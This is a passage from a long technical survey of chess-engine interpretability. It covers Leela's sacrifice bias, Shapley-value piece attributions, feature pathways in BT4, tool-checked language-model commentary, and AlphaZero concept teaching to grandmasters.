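| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

(The normal policy gets 0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles with one node by definition, and it gets at least 99.98 per cent of the solved ones at every budget.)

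On forgotten puzzles, the normal engine needs about 32 nodes to do as well as the layer 13 version does with eight. As in the queen ending, the search corrects the policy head, and it depends on the value head to do so. In most of the 49 puzzles where the training search missed the solution, the value head had rated the position after the correct move as lost, so the search soon stopped exploring that move.

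### What a missing sacrifice can tell us

The network plays about 600 Elo points stronger when its move is read from the final layer instead of layer 13. Some of that gain may come from a bias against sacrifices, because most moves that give up a piece are bad, and a player choosing without search needs some protection against sacrifices that almost work. Such a bias can help in the great majority of positions and still make the network reject a sound sacrifice in a few.

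If a single forward pass doesn't select a sacrifice, we can't infer that the network never represented it. The sacrifice may have ranked first at layer 12 and then fallen behind a king move. Lin and colleagues found that Leela's network evaluates several moves in parallel, so the later layers may be choosing among candidates that were all present earlier, rather than accepting or rejecting a single plan.

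The network has so many layers that someone searching them for the right move would often find it. A brief lead for that move in one layer should therefore count for little as evidence of understanding without further evidence like the ablation of L12H12. A network that computes the key line and then plays the losing king move has part of what positional understanding requires, but its judgement has still failed.

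The preference for safety resembles a player's temperament, which usually helps but hurts in exceptional positions. It isn't arbitrary in the way the choice of reply to the Ruy Lopez is, because the moves here differ greatly in value and the errors tend to favor safety. Other training runs may well share it, since they would learn from similar games.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns sacrifices with a payoff that can be calculated. The closest to a positional choice is a puzzle in which Black can give up a rook to win material by force. The network gives the sacrifice 88.0 per cent at layer 10 but only 12.1 per cent by the end, when it ranks behind two quiet rook moves. Stockfish rates both rook moves as almost exactly level, so the network passes up a win for a playable position, which is what people usually mean by playing safe.

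A discarded positional sacrifice would be harder for search to recover. In the puzzles, the value head's estimate usually reflects the win one move after the sacrifice. After AlphaZero's bishop sacrifice in the French Defence, the gain took much longer to appear. If caution also lowers the value head's estimates after positional sacrifices, more search would make the engine reject them with greater confidence. Sandmann and colleagues didn't test this.

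## Attempts to explain an engine's evaluation in human terms

Stockfish 8's evaluation is a sum of named terms, so a player can see which term makes it favour White. Leela's network has no such terms, and "safety" is a name people give to a change in the numbers inside it. A recent Leela network uses about 240 million parameters to evaluate a position, and a single parameter means nothing to a player. The search then averages these evaluations over thousands of positions, most of which will never occur in the game.

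The position in "Risky rooks" just after AlphaZero's rook landed on f6 shows how little the final number gives away. White is four pawns behind, and Black's queen is shut in on h8. Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, had two modern engines evaluate it and converted each score *s*, in hundredths of a pawn, into a winning probability for White:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 *s*))

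Stockfish 17.1 came out at 0.906 and Leela at 0.671, or about +0.8 and +0.3 on the value head's scale from −1 to +1.

White would also get +0.8 for being six pawns ahead in an otherwise equal position. The number doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the trapped queen, the rook on f6, the bishop pointing towards Black's king, or a forced win that the search has found. It is also easy to misread as 0.8 pawns, because most chess programs display evaluations in pawns. By the same formula, an advantage of 0.8 pawns is only a 57 per cent chance of winning. The gap between the two engines doesn't explain the evaluation either, since they may weigh the trapped queen differently, or the formula may suit one engine's scores better.

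### Dividing the evaluation among the pieces

Chess authors have long advised players to imagine a piece off the board to see what it contributes. Spinnato turns this habit into a calculation with Shapley values, the method that Pálsson and Björnsson applied to Stockfish's hand-written terms. The credit for piece *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

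Here *n* is the number of pieces and pawns, not counting the kings. The sum runs over every set *S* of these that excludes piece *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the engine's evaluation of a board with only the kings and the pieces in *S*. If someone starts with the kings and adds the other pieces in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the pieces in *S* are added before *i*. The second bracket is how much adding *i* to that board changes the evaluation. A piece's credit is therefore its average contribution over all possible orders.

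With two pieces there are only two orders. One of Spinnato's boards has a white rook on e4 and a black queen on c6, with White to move:

| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning probability |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Rook only | 98.3% |
| Queen only | 1.7% |
| Rook and queen | 27.7% |

The rook adds 48.3 percentage points if it is placed first and 26.0 if it is placed after the queen, so its credit is the average of the two, 37.15. The queen subtracts 48.3 points if it is placed first and 70.6 if it is placed second, so its credit is −59.45. Starting from 50 and adding both credits gives 27.7, the evaluation of the full board. The method's main attraction is that the credits always add up in this way.

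The credits given to pieces often agree with what a coach would point out. In one rook ending, White's active rook gets a credit of 0.56, while Black's rook, hemmed in by pawns, is worth only 0.32 to Black. In another position, a white bishop pins Black's queen to the king, and the queen gets less credit than Black's rook.

For "Risky rooks", the credits look like this:

| Piece | Stockfish | Leela |
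|---|---|---|
| White's queen on f4 | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| White's rook on f6 | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Black's queen on h8 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Black's rook on e7 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Black's rook on f8 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| White's bishop on b3 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| White's pawn on h6 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| All other pawns together | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The table shows that the largest disagreements are over the rook on f6 and Black's queen. But it doesn't show that the queen has no safe move, which any commentator would mention first. Both engines still value the queen above either of Black's rooks.

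Averaging over the orders in which pieces are added causes this. Four other pieces keep the queen shut in: Black's own pawn on h7, White's pawn on h6, the rook on f6, and White's queen, which protects that rook. In a random order, all four come before Black's queen only one time in five. The rest of the time, the queen is added to a board where it can move or win something, and it gets credit for that. The pawn on h6 gets little credit because guarding g7 matters only when the other three are there too.

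Any additive method has trouble with pieces that matter only together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a queen and a bishop together raise White's chances from 50 to 100 per cent, but neither does anything alone. Each gets a credit of 25 points, the same as if each had added 25 points independently. Yet removing one of them lowers White's chances by 50 points in the first case and 25 in the second. Spinnato warns that a credit is not the effect of removing a piece. For example, the rook on e4 has a credit of 37 points, but removing it from the full board changes the evaluation by 26.

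Positional sacrifices are hard for the method to explain because the player usually gives up material for a relation between pieces, such as a knight on a square that no pawn can attack. The kings get no credit because an engine can't evaluate a board without them, so an exposed king affects only the credit given to the pieces around it. Some credit also comes from boards with pieces removed that have little to do with the game. In one lost position, a white pawn on f4 gets negative credit because White could give checkmate without it on several of these boards, though not on the real one.

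The number of boards doubles with each extra piece, and Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces. "Risky rooks" has 16 pieces besides the kings, which gives 65,536 possible boards, and the method samples at most 10,000 of them. AlphaZero's sacrifices often come much earlier in the game, with more pieces on the board. Many of the boards are also unlike positions that occur in play, and Leela's evaluations are less reliable on unfamiliar positions.

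### When a good explanation is the wrong one

"White is better because Black's queen is shut in" is a plausible explanation because it is true of this position and would satisfy most players. It is faithful to Leela's evaluation only if that evaluation depends on the queen being shut in. Leela's 0.671 might instead result mainly from how close White's pieces are to Black's king, in which case the explanation would be good chess teaching but would misdescribe how the engine evaluated the position.

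A plausible description of play in human terms can be produced without an engine. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, score each position on seven measures, including material, mobility and pressure on the enemy pieces, and define by hand the range of scores that counts as a positional sacrifice. They report that White's scores in a 1961 game between Tigran Petrosian and Luděk Pachman entered this range and stayed there for two moves, in line with expert commentary on the game. Because the label depends only on the positions, it would fit just as well if a beginner had made the same moves by accident.

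A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the factor it identifies and seeing whether the evaluation changes as expected. In "Risky rooks", the tester could put White's pawn on h5 instead of h6. Material stays the same, but Black's queen can now escape to g7. If the explanation is faithful, White's evaluation should fall sharply, while a pawn move on the far side of the board should barely affect it. A tester can also make the change in the network's activations.

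### Features in Leela's network

Instead of probing for concepts chosen in advance, Lin and colleagues let a training procedure find the features in BT4 and named them afterwards. They trained a simplified stand-in for each part of each layer. If **x** is the list of activations that enters one of these parts, the stand-in computes

**z** = Top-*K*(*W*₁**x** + **b**₁), **ŷ** = *W*₂**z** + **b**₂

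The first step measures how strongly **x** matches each of 16,384 features, keeps the 30 strongest and sets the rest to zero. The second step rebuilds the part's output **ŷ** from those 30. A similar stand-in for attention also records which square the information came from. These approximations account for more than 60 per cent of the variation in each original output and are least accurate for attention in the middle layers.

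Three players, rated from about 1000 to above 2100, judged the results without knowing which kind of unit they were looking at. They scored from 1 to 5 how consistent the positions that activated each unit were, and how complex the pattern was:

| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

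The features are much easier to interpret than single neurons, though most represent fairly simple patterns. A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is accurate. Lin and colleagues checked some labels against written rules. A feature for enemy knights was active only on enemy knights, but one labelled as marking squares where a queen or rook can give checkmate fitted its rule in only 64.5 per cent of its activations. Some of these mismatches may have occurred because the rules were too coarse.

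Two features in the last layer come closest to an evaluation. One is active across the whole board when the value head's estimate is above 0.8, and the other when it is below −0.8. But a feature that means "White is winning" doesn't explain the evaluation any better than the number itself does.

To explain a move, the researchers switch off each feature in turn and keep the 200 whose removal changes the move's probability most. They then link two features if switching off the earlier one changes the later one by more than a tenth. The resulting network, which they call a reasoning pathway, explains the policy head's choice of move, not the value head's estimate.

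### The pawn on g2

Their main case is the checkmate in one that BT4 ranked only second. White's queen on h3 can take the pawn on h7. This is checkmate because White's bishop on d3 protects h7 and Black's rook on f7 doesn't guard it. The pathway contains features for both facts, and the researchers tested each one.

Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent, a small drop given that the move would lose the queen if the bishop weren't there. A much stronger push against the same features lowered it to 0.7 per cent. Lin and colleagues explain the weak first result by saying that many layers hold similar information, so removing some of it does little. This may well be right, although a strong push can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the bishop.

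The rook test is more convincing. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook guards along its row. This feature was active on g7, where a black knight stands, but not on h7. When the researchers copied the feature's activation to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 per cent.

The pawn on White's own g2 square has a much larger effect, although it has no part in the checkmate:

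| Change | Queen takes h7, mate | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Remove the pawn from g2 | 91.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Switch off the feature for White's own pawns on g2 | 90.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overrates White's defences. When the pawn is on g2, it protects White's queen on h3, and the network treats White's position as stable and so favours a cautious move. They call this "defensive fixation".

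Their own tests support only part of this account. Switching off the pawn feature weakened a feature for queen exchanges on h3 by 37 per cent, and that feature tends to be stronger when the queen has protection. But directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 63 when the pawn disappeared. They also copied a feature for threats from g2 to g7, which should make the pawn capture on g7 look riskier. The capture's probability fell by 3.2 points, not by 35. The pawn clearly affects BT4's choice, but the two proposed steps account for very little of that effect.

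The size of the jump is also a little misleading. The policy head gives each move a score and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, so a move's probability can rise just because its rivals' scores fall. Removing the pawn sharply lowered the scores of both rivals, which alone would have raised the mate's probability to about 73 per cent. The pawn is relevant to the rivals, since it guards the queen. The mate's own score also rose, which is harder to justify on chess grounds. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* avoids the influence of rival moves by measuring how an ablation changes the score of a single move.

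Comparing moves also requires examining more than one pathway. The 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves have an average overlap of 7 per cent of the combined set, falling to under 2 per cent when the network strongly prefers one move. A list of the reasons for a sacrifice will therefore omit most of what influenced the alternative.

### The knight sacrifice and features in Maia-3

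In an appendix, Lin and colleagues present a pathway for BT4's knight sacrifice on e5. Besides the open file for White's rook and the other factors already described, they mention that once the knight has moved, Black's bishop on b7 no longer attacks it. They write that the pathway "suggests" these considerations, which they compare to a grandmaster's.

They describe no test of this pathway like those for the checkmate. A tester could block the rook's file with a piece that has little other effect and see whether the network becomes less likely to choose the sacrifice. Without such a test, the explanation for the best-documented case of a neural network choosing a partly positional sacrifice is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it is faithful. The checkmate example gives reason for caution, because the account of the g2 pawn was also reasonable but turned out to explain little.

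*Chessformer* applies a similar method to two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3. Its labels for a sample of features include some clearly positional ones:

- a vulnerable king in the corner
- a bishop on a strong diagonal, often together with a queen
- a square where a piece can block an enemy pawn's advance

The order of the features is arbitrary, so the first twenty from each layer make a fairly unbiased sample. At least six of these forty are labelled "not interpretable", and another responds either to a rook in the corner or to a possible advance by a centre pawn. The labels describe the positions that activate each feature most. The researchers didn't test what happens when the features are switched off, and they call the results preliminary.

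Maia-3, like Maia-2, predicts human moves, so a feature that represents a vulnerable king might help it predict that people will attack, whether or not the attack is good. Explaining one of its predictions is therefore more like explaining a habit of human players than explaining why a move works.

Its rating setting does make one useful experiment possible. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. For each move, it calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

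depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

The depth increased with the rating for every type of move tested. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, it rose by 0.88 layers. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads, which seem to follow the way a knight moves, contributed four to eight times as much at the highest rating as at the lowest. So changing only the rating setting can change how the network arrives at the same move from the same position.

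For 12 of the 13 puzzle themes in the study, the depth for the solution rose more than the depth for the best alternative move. The exception was sacrifices, where the extra rise was 0.012 layers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes zero. A likely reason is that people group sacrifices together because they notice the lost material, while the network handles these tactics in different ways. If so, explaining a move only as "the engine saw a sacrifice" does not identify anything in the network.

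### Comments in words

Language models can write comments that sound like a coach's, which makes their errors easy to miss. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, built a system that checks such comments. A language model splits each comment into small claims and chooses a tool to check each one, such as Stockfish or a program that lists attacked squares or plays out a line. One comment said that a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to enter Black's position along the e-file. The first claim was true, but the queen didn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

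The researchers also took the main ideas from experts' comments on 125 positions and counted how many of them each model mentioned. They tested the models with and without access to the chess tools:

| Model | False claims, without tools | False claims, with tools | Expert ideas covered, without tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
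| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Stronger models have come out since, so the error rates have probably fallen, but the checking method will stay relevant for longer. A language model without tools is a poor judge of comments. An earlier system of that kind gave high marks for relevance to 40 per cent of the comments in which at least half the checked claims were false. A judge with tools does better but is still unreliable. Four experienced players nearly always agreed with it when it rejected a claim, but much less often when it accepted one, so the true error rates may be higher than those in the table.

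The system can check that a knight stands on a certain square, but not that the knight is worth a rook there. Hebbar and colleagues leave purely strategic claims out of the error rate because no tool can verify them, yet such claims make up most of a comment on a positional sacrifice. Comparison with the experts' comments provides some check on these claims, but a model gets no credit for a sound idea that the expert didn't mention.

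These checks test whether a comment is true of the position, but a comment could pass all of them and have nothing to do with why the engine chose the move. The way researchers prepare training data can make this problem worse. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a collection of human comments from books and forums, from which the researchers removed those that contradicted the engine's evaluation of a move. This is sensible for teaching, but a model trained on the remaining comments learns to give human reasons for moves that engines also rate highly.

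### Language models connected to Leela

Two recent systems give the language model direct access to Leela's activations. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the language model reads a short text listing Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values. Both versions received the text, and one also received a compressed form of the activations. The version with activations did better on all six tasks, and people preferred its commentary for strategic insight and depth. The text-only version hardly improved at commentary during training.

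Leela's activations therefore contain information useful for commentary that the list of moves leaves out. S I and colleagues argue that no text can convey it faithfully. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because the only text it tested was a list of moves and numbers, which contains no reasons.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that connects a small language model to BT5, a later Leela network. QUEEN names a move, predicts how play will continue and explains both in prose. Its estimated rating of 2697 is close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its first move was sound in 97 per cent, and its whole predicted line was free of serious mistakes in 67 per cent.

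QUEEN's prose was weaker. GPT-5.6-Sol gave QUEEN's comments 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and its own 3.61. A model isn't an ideal judge of its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept the criticism of QUEEN. QUEEN improves by combining its own explanations of the positions after several candidate moves, so a mistake in one explanation can pass into the next round of training.

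They also worried that QUEEN might copy the move from Leela's policy head and then invent a reason. They tested it on 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best, and it chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 per cent of them, so it doesn't simply copy. But when five moves are almost equal, the choice among them may be arbitrary, and two systems could easily differ without a reason for either choice. When QUEEN differs from Leela, its prose also can't explain Leela's choice. The check doesn't show whether the prose reflects the basis for QUEEN's own move.

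Another of their experiments gives some cause for doubt. QUEEN first learned to write explanations from examples by GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers trained a second version on examples that a program had filled in from the terms of Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. After four rounds of training, the first version had a rating of 2346 and the second 2497. Different sources of reasons led to similar playing strength, which would be surprising if the reasons did much to determine the moves. The two versions may have learned to reason differently and equally well, but the moves may also come mostly from Leela's activations, with the explanations written to fit them.

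A direct test would change something mentioned in the explanation. If QUEEN's explanation for a sacrifice is that Black's king has no safe square, a tester could change the position to give the king one. QUEEN should then stop recommending the sacrifice, or at least stop giving that reason. If it still recommends the move and gives a new reason that sounds equally good, the first explanation was probably not faithful. The tester could also keep the position fixed and steer Leela's activations to see whether the move and the explanation change together.

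Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, use a more practical standard, judging a description of an engine's strategy by how well it conveys that strategy to human players and language models. They stress that the evaluation must go beyond the main line, because a description may fit the expected moves but be no help once the opponent plays something else. They also found limits to describing strategies only in standard chess concepts and to replacing human evaluators with language models. A description that passes such a test could tell a player what to do next and still misstate how the engine works.

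## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A chess coach can teach an idea without describing it by showing a pupil several positions in which it works. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with an engine's ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that might explain its choice of plan, kept those that a weaker network could learn from, and showed examples to four leading grandmasters. If the grandmasters then found better moves in new positions, they must have learned something about chess from the examples.

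### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

Probes such as those of McGrath and colleagues start from a list of human concepts. Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's tree search. In any position the search produces a line of play that it prefers and many others that it values less or visits less often. The researchers looked for a direction **v** in the activations that is more strongly present all along the preferred line than along a worse one:

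minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations in one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**ₜ⁻ is the same for the worse line. Minimising ‖**v**‖₁ pushes most of the numbers in **v** to zero, like the penalty on a probe's weights. (As written, a direction made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so a usable calculation needs some margin between the two sides.)

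Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has only three activations. They are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 in the worse one. A direction that uses only the first activation scores the preferred line higher, 0.9 to 0.4, so it could represent the concept. The second activation is lower in the preferred line, and the third is the same in both. With thousands of activations, many directions would separate two lines. The researchers therefore ruled out more directions by adding worse lines that branch off one move later, two moves later and so on.

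AlphaZero may choose a line to increase something, such as the activity of its pieces, or to avoid something, such as losing a piece. For the second kind of concept, the researchers reversed the inequality. AlphaZero's choice between two lines could also be arbitrary, so they ignored pairs with similar value estimates and similar visit counts.

That removes the most obvious ties but perhaps not all of them. For instance, the two main replies in the Ruy Lopez could get through, because a network can rate them about equally and still give one nearly all the visits.

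To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions from its games in which two versions, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. A 75-point lead corresponds to a score of about 61 per cent, so the later version's choices should be somewhat better on average, though they might be no better in any single position.

The researchers searched two late layers, 19 and 23, because AlphaZero's games seemed to produce activations there that human games did not. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The board positions, as encoded for the network, were no more varied in AlphaZero's games. However, the extra directions don't necessarily represent good ideas, since an engine that often played odd but harmless moves might also produce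 them.

### Teaching a weaker network first

Many of the directions found this way fit only one position or correspond to something people already know, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. The first stage tested whether another network could learn from them.

For each concept, they collected new positions ("prototypes") in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one whose first choice agreed with the teacher's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the teacher's policy head on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two networks' first choices agreed on the rest. Both networks used the policy head alone, so a successful student had learned to pick these moves without search.

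To test whether any lessons from a much stronger player would help as much, the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. In the published examples, the student had trained for only 16,000 steps, a stage at which the version studied by McGrath and colleagues still had crude piece values. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student agreed with the teacher about as often as versions with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play did.

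The students that studied prototypes also did better on the random positions than the students that had trained on random positions. Some of what they learned must therefore have been useful beyond a single concept. The prototypes may have been more instructive than average.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. For the second stage, the researchers extracted a set of basic directions from the activations in human games and another from those in AlphaZero's games. They measured how well a combination of *k* directions from each set could rebuild the concept:

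novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ *β*ᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ *γ*ᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

The vectors **u**ᵢʰ come from human games and **u**ᵢᵃ from AlphaZero's, and each minimum is over the weights *β*ᵢ or *γ*ᵢ. A positive score means that the vectors from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both filters.

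The novelty score compares games, so it doesn't measure what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get to use it, because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The comparison also favors AlphaZero's games, because the concepts came from them. The score doesn't measure whether the moves are sound either, since a new idea can be bad.

### Four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held some kind of world championship title. The published scores don't include their names.

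Each player worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, and the study had three phases:

1. The player chose a move in four positions per concept.
2. The player saw the same positions again, now with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player chose a move in new positions for the same concepts, again four for each.

The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first or third phase and never named or described the concepts. They counted a position as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

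| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For the fourth player, the paper prints a gain of 6 points, but the scores it gives work out at 9.)

All four grandmasters improved, and together they solved nearly half of the positions, up from a quarter. The first player accounted for 5 of the 11 extra solutions. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

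Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 positions can't produce one much below 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still pass the usual significance test, but not by much, and concepts taught to the same player aren't really independent. A simpler test that only counts rises and falls gives a weaker result, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about one time in nine. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

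### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one position from the first phase, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, as most strong players would. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

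AlphaZero's main line shows why that difference matters. After Black castles, White's knight takes a knight on d4, a pawn takes back, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black's other knight then moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

After the knight trade, White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or nine pawns' worth of material for seven. No forced line wins back the difference, and White continues to develop. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on h7.

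Black can avoid these lines, but the pawn on h6 matters in quieter ones too. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* points out that after the immediate bishop move to e3, Black can trade knights on f3, put the other knight on h5 and advance the f-pawn with a good position. That advance is less effective when the pawn is already on h6.

So the choice between g5 and e3 for the bishop depends on where one enemy pawn stands, though it looks like a matter of taste. Players have long known that provoking a weakness can help, but how AlphaZero used the idea surprised the researchers.

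In a second position for the same concept, White's queen makes a quiet move to d2. In one line, this prepares to give up the b-pawn, even though White's king stands behind it on b1. The grandmaster missed this move too, and later called it useful but described the pawn advance as "not natural". For this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four positions before the lesson and two of four after it.

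The players' other comments were mostly admiring. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They also found the positions very complicated, even when they could see AlphaZero's lines. Their approval counts as some evidence that the moves were good, since grandmasters can recognise a pointless move. But they knew the moves were AlphaZero's, and Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero's chess.

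### What else could explain the improvement

The grandmasters improved in the third phase on positions they hadn't seen before, so memory can't explain the improvement. AlphaZero's choices must follow some pattern, one simple enough for a person to pick up from four examples. If the choices had been random, those examples wouldn't have helped anyone with the next four positions.

However, the players could have picked up a much cruder pattern than the concept. By the end of the second phase, each had seen a dozen or more positions in which AlphaZero's move was often not the natural one. They could have learned that their first idea was probably wrong and that they should look for a quiet move elsewhere, which would help in the final phase even if they hadn't learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have primed the players in this way, but they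 think the effect was probably limited because top players look for unusual ideas all the time. That is a fair point about which moves grandmasters consider, but choosing among those moves is harder, and a hint about the type of answer would help even a world champion do it.

The usual way to deal with this is a control group that studies AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then takes the same final test. The researchers made that comparison with the student networks but don't report one for the grandmasters. Recruiting more world champions is difficult, so it would be easier to test each player on another player's concepts as well. If Kramnik improved as much on concepts that only Hou had studied as on his own, he would have learned something general rather than the specific concepts he was taught.

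With only four positions per phase, chance can also affect the results a lot. Random assignment keeps one phase from being systematically harder than another, but a concept's two hardest positions could easily end up in the same phase. This may explain some of the falls as well as some of the rises.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt. It suggests that players often know the relevant idea and see that it applies, but reject the move because they miss something critical later in the line. In the queen sacrifice, they would have to foresee the capture on g4 at move 13 when choosing their ninth move. AlphaZero's advantage would then lie in calculation rather than concepts. This doesn't by itself explain why the players improved, since looking at a few solutions shouldn't make a grandmaster calculate better. But the examples may have shown them which lines to examine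 longer, which would be enough to raise their scores.

### Predicting AlphaZero or playing better chess

A more basic difficulty is that the study measured success by agreement with AlphaZero's moves, for both the student network and the grandmasters. Either could agree with AlphaZero more often without playing any better.

The same experiment would count a preference for one opening move as a concept. If a student studied a training run that nearly always answers the Ruy Lopez with 3...a6, and then got similar positions to solve, it would soon choose 3...a6 too. A student of another run would learn the Berlin Defence just as successfully. A student could also learn the habit of one player in Zahavy and colleagues' team of ten, which often put a bishop behind its g-pawn. That habit is regular and easy to demonstrate and copy, and it made the player recognisable without making it the strongest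 of the ten.

Transfer is therefore evidence that AlphaZero's choices follow a pattern, but the pattern could still be an arbitrary preference that another training run might not share. Evidence against that would have to show that the moves are better by some independent measure.

Some of the positions arguably teach players something about chess. In one, most players would use a rook to continue attacking Black's king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps White's advantage. If they are right, a player benefits from learning to find it, wherever the idea came from.

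The scores can't show whether the same is true of the other positions, because they measure only agreement with AlphaZero's solution. If another move was just as good in some of them, a player who switched from that move to AlphaZero's would appear to have learned something without playing any better.

Scoring moves by their quality would largely solve the problem. Several independently trained engines could estimate how much expected score each of the player's moves gives away compared with the best move, before and after the lesson. This rule would not penalize a player for choosing a different but equally good move, or reward one for copying a habit that doesn't improve play. Researchers could also apply it to the answers the grandmasters have already given.

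### Ideas without a name

Teaching by example avoids having to put an engine's reasons into words, but it leaves some doubt about what the players learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the two worked positions as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit much of strong chess. They also estimated how the concept relates to familiar ones and found links with gaining space and recapturing material.

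In the discussion under *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a reader called CheckRaiseMate couldn't find a common theme in the two positions. Another reader suggested sacrificing material to open space around the enemy king as the theme, and added that chess ideas are much easier to teach once they have a name. The blog's author replied that the concept is AlphaZero's own and is a kind of mixture of simpler ones.

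Either the positions share something that people can't yet name, or the direction in the activations groups together positions that have little in common to a chess player. The grandmaster solved two of the four positions, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Both solved positions involve a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice, and a player could look for that in the final phase without having grasped whatever the direction represents. Lomasov and colleagues found human concepts harder to read in the late layers of another chess network, so a direction from AlphaZero's late layers may well not correspond neatly to any human concept.

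### When a good move doesn't help the person who plays it

Even a sound idea may not improve a player's results. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) had 20 club players play 600 games that began just after a move had been chosen for them. The move was the one Stockfish rated highest, a typical human move, or the one that a network trained on human games predicted would work best for someone of that player's rating.

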